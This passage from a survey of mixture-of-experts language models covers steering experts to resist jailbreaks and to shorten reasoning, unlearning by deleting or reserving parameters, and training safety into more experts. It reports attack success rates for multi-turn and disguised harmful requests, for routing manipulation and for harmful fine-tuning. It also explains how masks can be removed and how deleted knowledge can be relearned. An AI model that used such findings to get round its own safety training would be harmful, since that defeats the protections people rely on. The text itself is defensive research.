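In the introduction's example, four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Adding 1.0 to expert 3's score would put it in second place, and the router would select experts 1 and 3 with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. On another token, where expert 3 scores only −0.5, the same addition would leave it behind expert 2 and change nothing. SteerMoE's rule would select expert 3 both times. With a fixed addition, selection still depends partly on the router's original scores for each token.

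The researchers tested seven models on multi-turn attacks. On average, the share of conversations in which every response was safe and coherent rose from 52.5% to 83.9%. Refusals of harmless questions rose by 3.3 percentage points, and average accuracy on three general benchmarks fell by 3.8 points.

They also used another language model as an attacker. It was told that the target had a fixed mask, and it could rewrite its requests after each refusal. In three models, the share of harmful goals the attacker failed to achieve rose from 30.7% to 74.3%. This is the best evidence so far that expert steering can keep working on unusual inputs, although the attacker still achieved about a quarter of its goals. But the attacker could only send messages and had no access to the model's parameters.

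The control experiments are also stronger than those for SteerMoE. When te Lintelo and colleagues applied the same adjustments to randomly chosen experts, the models became slightly worse than with no mask. They also trained a prediction network that read the tokens in random order. Its accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 94.5% for the normal network, but its mask was far weaker (last row of the table). Predicting a behavior from router scores is therefore much easier than finding the experts that change it.

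| Version, tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B | Success against multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|
| No mask | 47.2% |
| Learned mask | 89.2% |
| Same adjustments on random experts | 41.1% |
| Mask from the network that read tokens in random order | 57.7% |

The prediction network may have learned to recognize length or format rather than safety, since either could separate many of its examples. The examples of safe behavior were single harmful instructions that the model refused, while the examples of unsafe behavior were long conversations that ended in a harmful answer. The mask might then work by making a long conversation look to the router like a single plain request. That would still be useful, but it would not mean that the chosen experts detect harm.

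The mask also needs careful tuning. In Qwen3, making it about one seventh stronger than its best setting cut the success rate from 89% to 23%. Incoherent responses count as failures, so some of the additional failures may be nonsense rather than harmful answers.

On the same conversations, SteerMoE averaged only 58.4%. This comparison may understate SteerMoE's performance. Te Lintelo and colleagues describe it as setting experts' scores to plus or minus infinity, which would give a promoted expert all of the weight, but the published rule moves scores only just past the highest or lowest one. They also describe tuning their own method separately for each model but mention no similar search for SteerMoE.

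The same approach can control behaviors other than refusal. A different mask made four models less likely to offer personal opinions on political questions. They took no side on 75.4% of these questions, up from 31.8%, while the share of unrelated harmless questions they declined rose by 2.5 percentage points. In this case, moving the adjustments to random experts within the same layers kept part of the improvement, and more than half of it in Phi-3.5-MoE, so the choice of layer mattered as well as the choice of expert.

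### Making a model stop reasoning sooner

In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues used SteerMoE's rule to address reasoning models' tendency to reach an answer early and then check it repeatedly. They labeled each sentence of many reasoning traces as planning, deriving, checking or one of three other activities. They then found the experts that the router selected more often during each activity, and used a separate set of questions to decide which ones to suppress.

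Steering shortened the output by a median of 30.4% across four models and four sets of questions, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 percentage points. Suppressing the same number of random experts made the output longer in 14 of the 16 cases. Instructing the model to be brief shortened the output less than steering did in all 16.

The successful edits always suppressed planning experts. In a test on Qwen3, suppressing them shortened the output by 22%, while suppressing checking experts lengthened it by 5%. Wang and colleagues explain that a model begins each round of checking with a plan, such as trying another method, so if it plans to finish instead, it skips that round.

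They tested this explanation in Qwen3.6, a newer model from the same family, by steering only one part of each reasoning trace. Steering before the first answer barely shortened the reasoning, from 441 tokens to 422. Steering only after the first answer shortened it as much as steering throughout, and accuracy rose from 84% to 97%.

They also restarted the model from 314 points where it had already found an answer. Without steering, its next plan was to try something new in 23 cases and to finish in another 23. With the planning experts suppressed, it planned to try something new in 11 cases and to finish in 68. The model still made plans, so these experts do not seem necessary for planning itself.

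Shortening answers is the most convincing practical use of expert steering. The effect is large, the side effects are small, and the random controls show that the choice of experts matters. A user who wants shorter answers also has no reason to undo the change. But the result concerns how much a model computes, and promoting experts for particular kinds of reasoning did not reliably make the answers more accurate.

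### Activation steering that leaves the routing alone

Activation steering can accidentally change the routing. In *RARE*, Zhang and colleagues prevent this by removing the part of the steering vector that affects routing.

If R is the router's matrix, adding a steering vector u changes the scores by R·u. RARE replaces u with

u⊥ = u − QQᵀu

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of R. The subtraction removes everything that lies along those rows, so R·u⊥ = 0 and the scores in that layer stay the same. For example, if vectors have three numbers and the router uses only the first two, a steering vector of (0.4, −0.3, 1.0) becomes (0, 0, 1.0). In Qwen3, at least 1,920 of the 2,048 independent directions remain available.

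Later layers can turn this hidden change into one that affects their routers' scores. RARE therefore also runs the model without steering and, in selected later layers, removes any difference between the two runs that would change those scores. This keeps the routing close to the original but requires extra computation.

Zhang and colleagues compared RARE with representation engineering, an ordinary form of activation steering, in six models. One test measured how often a model gave the truthful answer the highest probability of several choices. In another, they tried to replace a fact, then measured whether the model preferred the new version and whether it still preferred the correct answer for a related fact. The table includes two ways of calculating RARE's steering vector. The simpler one takes the average difference between two sets of examples, and the other adjusts that difference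 for how much each set varies in each direction.

| Method | Truthful answer preferred | New fact preferred | Related fact kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.0% | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| Representation engineering | 42.2% | 28.8% | 68.8% |
| RARE, average difference | 46.5% | 80.4% | 13.8% |
| RARE, adjusted difference | 58.6% | 96.3% | 22.9% |

RARE had much stronger effects, but its edits to facts also changed many answers they were not meant to change. After an edit, the models kept the correct answer for a related fact only 22.9% of the time. The steering vector may mostly make the new word more likely everywhere rather than edit a single fact. A version that reduced this problem raised the figure to only 39.5%.

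The improvement in truthfulness is more promising, but it may also be partly specific to the test. The steering vector came from 200 questions in the same collection as the 200 test questions, so it could reflect the style of that collection's correct answers. The researchers did not measure how the vector affected the models' other abilities.

The table does not isolate the benefit of preserving the routing, because RARE and representation engineering also calculate their vectors differently. Only one experiment used identical vectors with and without the routing correction. Its goal was to weaken refusal, and the correction made steering much more effective in all six models.

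### Does expert steering beat activation steering?

No published experiment shows that expert steering works better than well-tuned activation steering. Fayyaz and colleagues did not compare SteerMoE with it on faithfulness or safer behavior. Wang and colleagues mainly compared their method with choosing random experts and with an instruction to be brief, although another group had already used activation steering to shorten reasoning.

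te Lintelo and colleagues give a reason for leaving out the comparison, namely that activation steering methods for dense models have no implementation for mixture-of-experts models. But Zhang and colleagues ran one such method on six of these models. It had little effect on truthfulness, which might be a weakness of the method or of the settings they used.

The sycophancy experiments by Hassani and colleagues provide more direct evidence, and they favor changing what the model computes over changing which experts run. RARE also changes the vectors that experts process while keeping the selection of experts nearly fixed. This is a form of activation steering, so RARE's success is not evidence for expert steering.

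A fair comparison would use the same model and the same examples to build both kinds of steering. Researchers would then increase the strength of each method until it lowered the score on a general benchmark by the same amount, perhaps two points, and compare the change in the target behavior. They would also need to test both against an attacker who adapts to each method. Until someone does this, the main advantages of expert steering are practical. It needs only a few additions to the router scores, and an operator can see which experts it promotes or suppresses.

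### Why removing a specialist may leave the knowledge behind

Steering leaves all the model's knowledge in its parameters, so deletion is more attractive to a developer who wants to publish a model without some dangerous knowledge. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) explains that deletion is difficult because what a model learns from a single sentence is spread across its parameters and mixed with the rest of its knowledge.

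Retraining without the unwanted text would solve the problem, but it costs too much for most organizations. Many unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model. The method in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* finds neurons that respond to the unwanted concepts and blocks their activity. It leaves the original parameters in place, so anyone who has them can remove the block.

Deleting an expert's parameters would be harder to undo than steering. But Lasy and colleagues found that experts that specialized on their own during ordinary training rarely deal with only one subject. Deleting one to remove a single kind of knowledge would therefore probably damage other knowledge too. Some of the unwanted knowledge could also remain in other experts, shared experts and attention.

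One possible solution is to make experts very small, so each has less room for unrelated content. In *Monet*, Park and colleagues (2025) gave every layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separate networks would take an enormous number of parameters, so they built each expert from two halves, with 512 versions of each half giving 512 × 512 combinations. Switching off the experts most associated with a subject lowered the model's performance mainly on that subject.

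This gives finer control, but switching off one of these experts does not delete its parameters, because each half is shared with 511 other experts and has to stay in the model. Most of the tiny experts in Ternovtsii and Bilak's model still responded to several things, so small size does not guarantee a single meaning.

Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found in *SEUF* that standard unlearning methods can badly damage mixture-of-experts models because the routing changes during unlearning. Their method identifies the expert most active on the unwanted knowledge and trains only that expert to forget it, changing about 0.06% of the model's parameters. An additional penalty keeps the router selecting that expert. This removed the unwanted knowledge more effectively and damaged the model less than applying the standard methods to the whole model.

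Without the penalty on the router, training might only teach the router to avoid the expert that stores the knowledge. The model would appear to have forgotten it, but someone could recover it by restoring the old routing. The penalty keeps the expert in use, so that training changes the expert itself. This does not prove that the knowledge was stored only in that expert.

Freezing the router's parameters does not solve this problem. *GRIP* (2026) found that routing on other text still changed when cybersecurity knowledge was removed from Qwen3 with the router frozen. Training altered the experts in earlier layers, which changed the vectors that reached later routers, so those routers selected different experts. The paper's method limits how the router can change and corrects it after training to match the new vectors.

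### Giving knowledge a removable place

A developer can decide during training where a model will store knowledge, instead of searching for it afterward. Cloud and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, called gradient routing. It controls which parameters learn from a text, unlike expert routing, which selects the experts that process it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a newer version called selective gradient masking. It works as follows:

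1. Before training, the developer reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the topic to be removed.
2. When the model trains on text about that topic, only the reserved parameters change.
3. When it trains on text that is clearly about something else, the training program sets the reserved parameters to zero. The rest of the model must learn to work without them.
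4. When the topic is uncertain, all the parameters can change.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

The fourth step makes the method tolerant of labeling mistakes. If some biology articles have no label, the reserved part still tends to receive most of their updates, because it has already learned about biology from the labeled articles and is active on the unlabeled ones too. Shilov and colleagues measured this pattern, which earlier work calls absorption, in small models. Removing suspect texts before training lacks this protection, because the whole model learns from every text that the filter misses.

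They first tested the method on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish. When some Spanish stories were unlabeled, deleting the reserved part removed more knowledge of Spanish compared with filtering, but also left the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did.

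The second test used English Wikipedia and a 254-million-parameter model, and the topic to remove was biology. At the same error on other topics, the new method produced a larger error on biology than either of two filters, one that removed only biology articles and one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach a given level of general knowledge.

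These were dense models, but the same idea can apply to whole experts, as in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Assigning content to experts avoids the main weakness of experts that specialize on their own, because the rest of the model is trained to work without the reserved part. A balancing loss that spreads every subject over all the experts could make it harder to keep one subject in a few of them, so developers might need to exclude the reserved experts from the balancing.

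### Can a model relearn what it lost?

Deleting parameters prevents someone from switching them back on, but that person can still retrain the model. Many unlearning methods offer little protection against retraining. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which supposedly forgotten information returned after a little fine-tuning, sometimes on unrelated tasks, or when a user rephrased the question.

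They tested this by training their Wikipedia models on biology again and measuring how much text each needed to match an ordinary model's error on the subject. They included RMU in the test, a widely used unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal representations of a topic.

| How the model lost biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
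| Filter for biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filter for biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved parameters deleted | 92 million tokens |

The model with deleted parameters needed as much text to relearn the knowledge as a model that had never trained on articles about biology or related subjects, so by this measure deletion left almost nothing that made relearning easier. The model treated with RMU needed only about one seventh as much text, so RMU seems to have hidden much of the knowledge without removing it.

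Relearning is still possible with this method. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, so 92 million tokens is a small amount for an organization that has the right texts. A much larger model might also relearn more quickly. Shilov and colleagues found that less knowledge leaked into the rest of the model as its size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but current models are far larger. They also measured general knowledge of biology, while the ability to carry out a dangerous procedure may depend on knowledge from several subjects.

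Deletion by design also requires a developer to choose the topic before training. It could work for a well-defined subject, such as the details of certain weapons. It is harder to apply to behaviors such as deception, which can occur in any subject and may draw on the same understanding of people that a model needs for honest work. If a developer discovers a danger only after training, the options are still to steer the model, remove the knowledge imperfectly through unlearning, or train again.

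## Does uneven expert use leave safety training uneven, and can training fix it?

Retraining can change a model's safety behavior, but it does not affect every expert equally, because an expert learns only from the tokens it receives. If the router rarely selects an expert while the model learns to refuse, that expert may change little. If an unusual request later sends tokens to it, its output could help produce a harmful answer. Routing collapse could make the problem worse by leaving more experts nearly unused.

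### From few updates to a harmful answer

This argument depends on five claims, some much better supported than others:

1. Safety training uses experts unevenly. Measurements in *MESA* support this, since the router selected a narrower set of experts for safety-related requests than for general ones.
2. Rarely selected experts receive fewer updates. This follows from top-k routing.
3. Fewer updates leave an expert less safe. This is an assumption. The expert may never have contributed to harmful answers, or a few examples may be enough to correct it.
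4. Unusual requests reach the neglected experts. Liang and colleagues found experts that were more active when a disguised request succeeded than when the model refused the plain version. They did not check whether the developers' safety training had neglected those experts.
5. The output of those experts contributes to the harmful answer. Retraining such experts made OLMoE much safer, so they can influence refusal, but this does not show that a lack of earlier training had made them unsafe.

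No one appears to have tested the whole argument in a language model. A test would count the safety-training tokens each expert received and check whether the experts with the fewest are the least safe.

He and colleagues derive how much training a rarely used expert loses. If the router selects an expert with probability p, then

average gradient = p × (average gradient when selected)

If the router selects an expert for a fraction p of tokens, the expert learns from about T · p of every T tokens. In a million tokens of safety training, a Qwen3-30B-A3B expert with an even share would process 62,500 tokens, while one selected 0.01% of the time would process 100. The second expert won't necessarily change 625 times less, because optimizers such as AdamW and Muon rescale small gradients.

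An expert can process an even share of all text and still receive almost no harmful requests, so balancing the load across experts does not guarantee even safety training. Extreme collapse might reduce the risk, because unusual requests would go to the same well-trained experts as everything else.

Safety training can also create neglected experts. Suppose expert 1 pushes the model toward complying with harmful requests and expert 2 pushes it toward refusing. Training can lower the error by correcting expert 1 or by sending it fewer harmful requests. Liang and colleagues call the second outcome an "alignment shortcut", because expert 1 stays uncorrected and a harmful request in a new disguise might reactivate it. To prevent this, they freeze the router while they retrain the experts. They then freeze the experts and train the router to send disguised harmful requests through the same experts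 as plain ones.

### Concentrated training in image networks

*Robust Experts* examines whether concentrated routing makes the favored experts in image classifiers more robust. The researchers added expert layers to ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two standard image networks, and trained the models on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with tiny pixel changes designed to cause mistakes.

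A Switch-style balancing loss did not prevent collapse, and most images still went to a few experts. The researchers then switched off the router in ResNet-18 and sent every image through a single expert. In three of the five sizes they tested, a group of experts classified attacked images more accurately than the complete model. These experts reached about 25% accuracy in networks with four or 16 experts and about 22% in those with 32, up to 7.5 percentage points better than an ordinary ResNet-18.

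The researchers suggest that concentrated routing gave the favored experts more consistent adversarial training. Their result makes this explanation doubtful. If the router sent nearly every image to one expert, the full model would be about as accurate as that expert, so any expert that clearly outperformed the full model would have to be one the router rarely used. Using one fixed expert also prevents an attack from changing the routing, which might explain part of the gain.

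A different balancing loss, based on entropy, spread the images more evenly and made the complete model more robust in nearly all configurations. Robustness improved as the number of experts rose to eight and then declined. The researchers think each expert in the larger networks may have received too little training. This partly supports the idea that neglected experts stay weak, but resisting pixel changes is a very different task from recognizing a harmful request.

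### Rarely used experts matter and are hard to retrain

He et al. conclude that rarely used experts hold knowledge the model needs. In their tests on gpt-oss and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, removing the least used 25% of experts lowered performance by more than 10%. This matters for safety because experts that contributed almost nothing would pose little risk. However, the tests measured general performance and not safety, so they don't show whether the knowledge in these experts contributes to harmful answers.

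An obvious remedy is to train the neglected experts directly, but *MESA*'s researchers found that this badly damaged general abilities. They offer a theoretical explanation. If a change of size ‖Δθ‖ is made to an expert with probability p, the expected increase in error is at most

½ · ‖Δθ‖² · p · Λ

Λ measures how sharply the error curves around the expert's current parameters. The researchers assume that Λ grows faster than 1/p as an expert becomes rarer, which makes the upper limit grow without bound. The conclusion that rare experts are fragile is therefore built into the assumption. The actual damage can also be low even when the upper limit is high. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

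He et al. instead rely on the two experts that their method runs on every token. After fine-tuning with this method on difficult reasoning problems, Qwen3 averaged 70.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 66.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that the same approach would preserve refusal.

### Routing drift after ordinary fine-tuning

Even after thorough safety training, later fine-tuning can change which experts process a harmful request. Kim and colleagues measured this drift at the last token of each request. If the original model gives expert *i* a probability of pᵢ and the fine-tuned model gives it qᵢ, the drift is

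Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The drift is zero when the probabilities are unchanged. In the introduction's four-expert example, swapping the scores of experts 2 and 3 would give a drift of 0.044.

Routing drift and harmful responses increased together even during training on ordinary instructions, and adding harmful examples increased both further. This could mean that drift sends harmful requests to experts with little safety training, but Kim and colleagues did not examine how safe the newly selected experts were.

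Their penalty on drift needs only 100 harmful requests, and applying it at intervals keeps the extra training time to about 2%. They tested eight models with 7 billion to 141 billion parameters. In the five largest, fine-tuning on purely harmful data raised the share of unsafe responses to between 67% and 84%, compared with between 2% and 8% when the penalty was applied. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen3 scored 88.8% with the penalty and 89.1% without it.

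This approach assumes the original routing is worth preserving. If that routing only steers harmful requests around uncorrected experts, as Liang and colleagues suspect, the penalty preserves this shortcut, and the model's safety still depends on the routing.

### Spreading safety over more experts

*MESA* aims to make a model less dependent on a few experts by training more of them to refuse. The method first ranks the experts by how often the router selects them on a mixture of harmful and ordinary requests. An expert's position f runs from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least used, and the cost of retraining it is

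C(f) = 1 / ((f + a)(100 − f)²)

With a = 20, the setting for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the penalty is lowest at f = 20. It is only 1.3 times as high for the most used expert, but 23 times as high for an expert at f = 90. The method therefore favors moderately used experts. It spreads safety more widely but does not correct the least used experts, which are the ones the original argument is about.

A technique called optimal transport then balances low cost against staying close to the model's existing pattern of expert use. During training, it also sets a target for the router on every harmful request:

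target for expert *i* ∝ pᵢ · exp(−Cᵢ/ε)

The formula has the same effect as subtracting Cᵢ/ε from expert i's router score, so a larger ε keeps the target closer to the original probabilities. In the four-expert example, subtracting 1.0 from expert 1's score would lower its probability from 0.61 to 0.36 and raise expert 3's from 0.14 to 0.22. On ordinary requests Cᵢ is zero, so the target is the original routing.

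The researchers compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the better of several sampled answers. The table's first two result columns give the share of safe responses to difficult harmful requests, and the others give accuracy on math problems, programming tasks and graduate-level science questions.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | Strata | GSM8K | MBPP+ | GPQA |
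|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, original | 43.4% | 70.5% | 56.0% | 46.2% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7% | 92.0% | 16.2% | 34.4% | 30.8% |
| GRPO | 44.1% | 64.0% | 59.1% | 44.4% | 24.2% |
| *MESA* | 90.9% | 95.0% | 66.1% | 45.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 75.3% | 88.0% | 96.7% | 75.6% | 54.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0% | 88.5% | 65.6% | 62.4% | 40.4% |
| GRPO | 94.4% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 76.0% | 52.0% |
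| *MESA* | 97.7% | 99.0% | 96.4% | 69.4% | 49.5% |

The method's advantage is clear in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In Qwen3, the method lowered scores by about 6 points in programming and 5 in science, while GRPO achieved most of the same safety with smaller drops.

The router targets also seem to matter more than the choice of experts for keeping Qwen3 useful. Training the selected experts and the router without those targets lowered Qwen3's GSM8K score to 49.2%, and adding the targets brought it back to 96.4%.

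Spreading safety over more experts should also help a model stay safe when it loses some of them. *MESA* tested this by masking experts, and its models stayed safer in most cases than the originals and than models trained with a method based on *SAFEX*. An attack that manipulates the routing never succeeded against *MESA*'s DeepSeek model, but succeeded 15.4% of the time against the one trained with the *SAFEX* method. The attack also never succeeded against the model with ordinary fine-tuning, so a model can resist it without being deliberately trained to spread safety over more experts.

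### Training the experts that always run

*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and puts the additional safety training in shared experts, which the router cannot bypass.

The researchers freeze the rest of the model and train small additions to the shared experts, amounting to between 0.06% and 0.25% of all parameters. The training data consist of about 41,000 pairs of a safer and a more harmful answer to the same request. The method, direct preference optimization, uses the error

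−log σ(m), where m = β · (change in log-probability of the safer answer − change in log-probability of the harmful answer)

The changes are relative to the original model, σ is the sigmoid function, and β scales the difference. At the start of training, m is zero and the error is 0.69. The error falls as the model favors the safer answer more strongly than the original model did.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, with an arrow separating the figures from before and after the added training. The third column of results shows this share after fine-tuning on harmful data. The last column shows average accuracy on five general benchmarks.

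| Model | Plain requests | Disguised requests | After harmful fine-tuning | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% | 49.9% → 49.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% | 43.9% → 43.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% | 61.5% → 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

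The method reduces usefulness very little, but some of the protection it provides is also very small. Disguised requests still succeeded between 24% and 58% of the time. A second version also discourages changes to neurons already associated with safety, with mixed results.

A comparison in Qwen1.5-MoE comes closest to testing whether more exposure produces better safety training. Training the shared experts with the second version lowered compliance with plain harmful requests from 27.5% to 13.1%. Training routed experts with about the same number of adjustable parameters lowered it only to 22.2%, and training routed experts with more than four times as many lowered it to 18.8%. The shared experts also learned the preference more strongly, with a final m of 5.3 compared with 3.3 for the smaller set of routed experts.

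This fits the argument that experts learn less about safety when they run less often. But a shared expert also influences every token when the model answers, so it could be more effective even if both kinds of expert learned equally well. Training both kinds worked best, with compliance at 8.2%.

Meng and colleagues describe the method as independent of the router, but this is only partly true, because a shared expert's output can change which experts later routers select. The method's effect also depends on the rest of the model. After the researchers disabled neurons associated with safety in the routed experts, Qwen3.5 with the added training complied with 13.2% of plain harmful requests and 49.1% of disguised ones, compared with 5.9% and 38.2% for the original model under the same conditions. In DeepSeekMoE-16B, by contrast, the added training lowered compliance with plain requests under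 these conditions from 74.2% to 13.8%.

The researchers suggest that Qwen3.5's shared experts are too small to compensate for losses elsewhere. Each has 512 neurons per layer, about a tenth as many as in Qwen1.5-MoE. Placing safety in shared experts is also impossible in models that have none, such as Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B. No one has compared this approach with *MESA*'s on the same model, so it is unclear whether spreading safety works better.

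### Safe answers from experts trained on harmful data

The method in *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies almost completely on the router. It is called SafeMoE (Kim and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated method). It starts from a dense model and adds small sets of parameters, each trained on harmful answers about one subject. These sets serve as experts, although they modify the model's feed-forward networks rather than replace them.

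The researchers then freeze the experts and train a router on 800 safe and informative answers. The router selects two experts for each token in every layer. They want the model to use the knowledge in the harmful data without repeating its dangerous content, so that it can give a helpful answer instead of a bare refusal.

With 18 experts, the share of safe answers from Mistral-7B rose from 17.4% to 90.8%. Informativeness, which another language model scored from 1 to 10, rose from 5.6 to 8.1. A version based on the smaller Qwen-3B gave safe answers only 62.4% of the time, up from 11.6%. The researchers report lower performance on general knowledge and math, and leave addressing it for future work.

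Training the experts on safe answers instead of harmful data made the model slightly safer in the four subjects tested, but it required 8,000 safe answers in addition to the 800 for the router. Experts trained on ordinary medical, financial and similar texts performed badly. Training on harmful data therefore seems to reduce the number of safe examples needed, but it doesn't improve safety more than having enough of them.

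The result complicates the argument about neglected experts, because an expert without safety training does not automatically produce a harmful answer. None of these experts received safety training, yet the model usually answered safely when the router combined them well. But the model's safety depends heavily on the routing. It gave unsafe answers in a test where each response used only one expert, chosen based on the last token of the request. The approach is also a poor fit for open-weight models, because anyone with the parameters would have the experts trained on harmful data.

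### Is spread-out safety harder to inspect?

If refusal depended on a few experts, an inspector could watch those experts or test them one at a time. These checks would be less informative if refusal were spread over many experts, but an inspector could still monitor the residual stream without knowing which experts are responsible.

*MESA* does not address this trade-off. The limitations it discusses are the cost of training and the lack of tests on very large models. It found that after training, the experts most active on harmful requests overlapped less with the original safety experts and more with those used for programming. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the overlap between the programming experts and those active on Strata, which includes disguised requests written as code, rose to 23%. *MESA* takes this as evidence that safety has spread to experts with other jobs, but overlap in use does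 not show which of these experts cause a refusal. If safety has spread in this way, an inspector could no longer examine it separately from programming ability.

Shared experts give an inspector a fixed place to look, but the safety-related neurons in them can change during training. Meng and colleagues found that, after training, simple classifiers could still separate harmful from harmless requests with more than 96% accuracy in every layer. The neurons most associated with harmful requests stayed mostly the same in Qwen1.5-MoE. In Qwen3.5, only 45% to 47% of the neurons identified before or after training were identified both times. If the two sets were equally large, nearly 40% of the original neurons would have dropped out. An inspector would have to map the safety-related neurons again after each round of training.

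## Do experts compete, and what does routing reveal about it?

An inspector could also watch the router scores for signs that parts of a model are pulling it in different directions. Researchers often describe experts as competing, but they use the word for at least three situations:

- Competition for selection: top-k routing offers each token a fixed number of places, so selecting one expert means leaving out another.
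- Competition for training signal: an expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so a token that trains one expert does not train those left out.
- Conflicting goals: some experts consistently push the model toward one outcome, such as helping, while others push it toward an incompatible one, such as refusing.

Experts compete to be selected on every token. Whether they also compete for training signal depends on how training measures their errors. Conflicting goals among experts would matter most for safety, but neither kind of competition implies that experts have them.

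### Two error functions from 1991

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, showed that a small change in the error function can make experts cooperate or compete. Let d be the desired output, oᵢ the output of expert *i*, and pᵢ the weight that the router (which they call a gating network) gives it. One function blends the outputs first and then measures the error:

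blended error = ‖d − Σ pᵢ oᵢ‖²

The other measures each expert's error separately and then averages:

separate error = Σ pᵢ ‖d − oᵢ‖²

Suppose the target is 1 and two experts with equal weights output 0 and 2. The blend is 1, so the blended error is 0 and training on it changes nothing. Each expert alone misses by 1, so the separate error is 1, and training on it moves both outputs toward the target.

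The two errors differ by the amount of disagreement between the experts. Writing ō for the blend,

separate error = blended error + Σ pᵢ ‖oᵢ − ō‖²

The blended error has no penalty for disagreement, so experts can give very different outputs as long as the differences cancel.

The blended error also makes each expert's training depend on the others' mistakes. Suppose the second expert outputs 4 instead of 2, which raises the blend to 2. Training on the blended error then lowers both outputs. The first expert's output falls from 0 to below 0, away from the target of 1, compensating for the second expert's mistake. Under the separate error, the first expert's output rises toward 1 regardless of what the second expert outputs.

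Jacobs and colleagues call the blended form cooperative and note that it tends to use many experts for each case. With the separate form, training raises an expert's weight when its error is below the weighted average and lowers it otherwise. The system therefore tends to assign each case to a single expert, which then gets most of the training on similar cases.

For their experiments they used a third version that sharpens this competition:

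error = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½ ‖d − oᵢ‖²)

If two equally weighted experts miss the target by 2 and 3, the separate error gives their outputs gradients of 2 and 3, so the worse expert changes faster. The third version gives gradients of about 1.85 and 0.23, so the better expert changes much faster and soon specializes in such cases.

Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures of four or eight experts to distinguish four vowels. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with weights near zero on every case. Researchers today would call this collapse, but Nowlan and Hinton (1991), who saw the same pattern with ten vowels in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, thought that losing surplus experts helped the system with new speakers. Their system misclassified 15.1% of the new speakers' vowels, compared with 23.3% for a single network.

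How the experts divided the work depended on the router's input. When the router received only sound frequencies, the experts divided the vowels by tongue position. When it received only the speaker's identity, and the frequencies went only to the experts, the experts divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. Competition for training signal can therefore produce clear specialists even when every expert is trained to give the correct answer.

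### What today's language models use

Today's language models use the blended form. Each layer adds the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs to the residual stream, and the training error depends on the whole model's prediction. In the simplified model that Xu and colleagues analyze, every expert receives the same error signal, scaled by its routing probability. Even under top-1 routing, an expert does not have to produce a complete answer, because its output is added to those of attention and earlier layers.

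The selected experts still compete for weight. Yoon and colleagues derive the gradient of the prediction error C with respect to the score of a selected expert *j*:

gⱼ · ∇C · (Eⱼ(h) − MoE(h))

Here ∇C is the direction in which changing the layer's output would raise the error fastest. Training raises an expert's score when its output would reduce the error more than the blend does. The score gradients always sum to zero over the selected experts, because the weighted average of their outputs is the blend itself. The direct effect of training is therefore to raise some selected experts' scores and lower others' by the same total amount.

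Experts can thus cooperate and compete in the same training step. In the example with outputs of 0 and 4, training raises the first expert's score and lowers the second's by the same amount. It also moves the first expert's output away from the target. Unselected experts get no gradient from the prediction error, which drives the feedback loop behind routing collapse.

### Routing as a congestion game

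In a congestion game, players choose between resources that become less attractive as more players use them, like drivers choosing between roads. Mouzouni applied this idea to routing, with tokens as the players, experts as the resources and load as the cost. If expert *i* has quality qᵢ and receives a share μᵢ of the tokens, a token that uses it has a cost of

−qᵢ + γ · μᵢ

The congestion coefficient γ sets how strongly crowding matters. A second parameter, λ, works like a softmax temperature and spreads the tokens' choices. At equilibrium, no token can lower its expected cost (including the term for spreading) by choosing differently, and the loads satisfy

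μᵢ ∝ exp((qᵢ − γ · μᵢ) / λ)

Congestion makes popular experts less attractive, which flattens the loads. A higher temperature also flattens them, and near an even load the two effects are almost impossible to tell apart. The argument has four steps:

1. With N experts, write each load as μᵢ = (1 + εᵢ)/N, where εᵢ is small if the load is nearly even.
2. Taking logarithms of the equilibrium condition gives λ · log(1 + εᵢ) + γ(1 + εᵢ)/N = qᵢ − c, where c is the same for every expert.
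3. For small εᵢ, log(1 + εᵢ) is close to εᵢ, so (λ + γ/N) · εᵢ is approximately qᵢ minus a constant.
4. An ordinary softmax with temperature T and no congestion makes T · εᵢ approximately qᵢ minus a constant. The loads therefore match when T = λ + γ/N.

The table shows this for two experts with λ = 1. Each entry is the better expert's load. By the formula, a congestion coefficient of 2 should look like a temperature of 2.

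| Difference in quality | No congestion, temperature 1 | Congestion of 2, temperature 1 | No congestion, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
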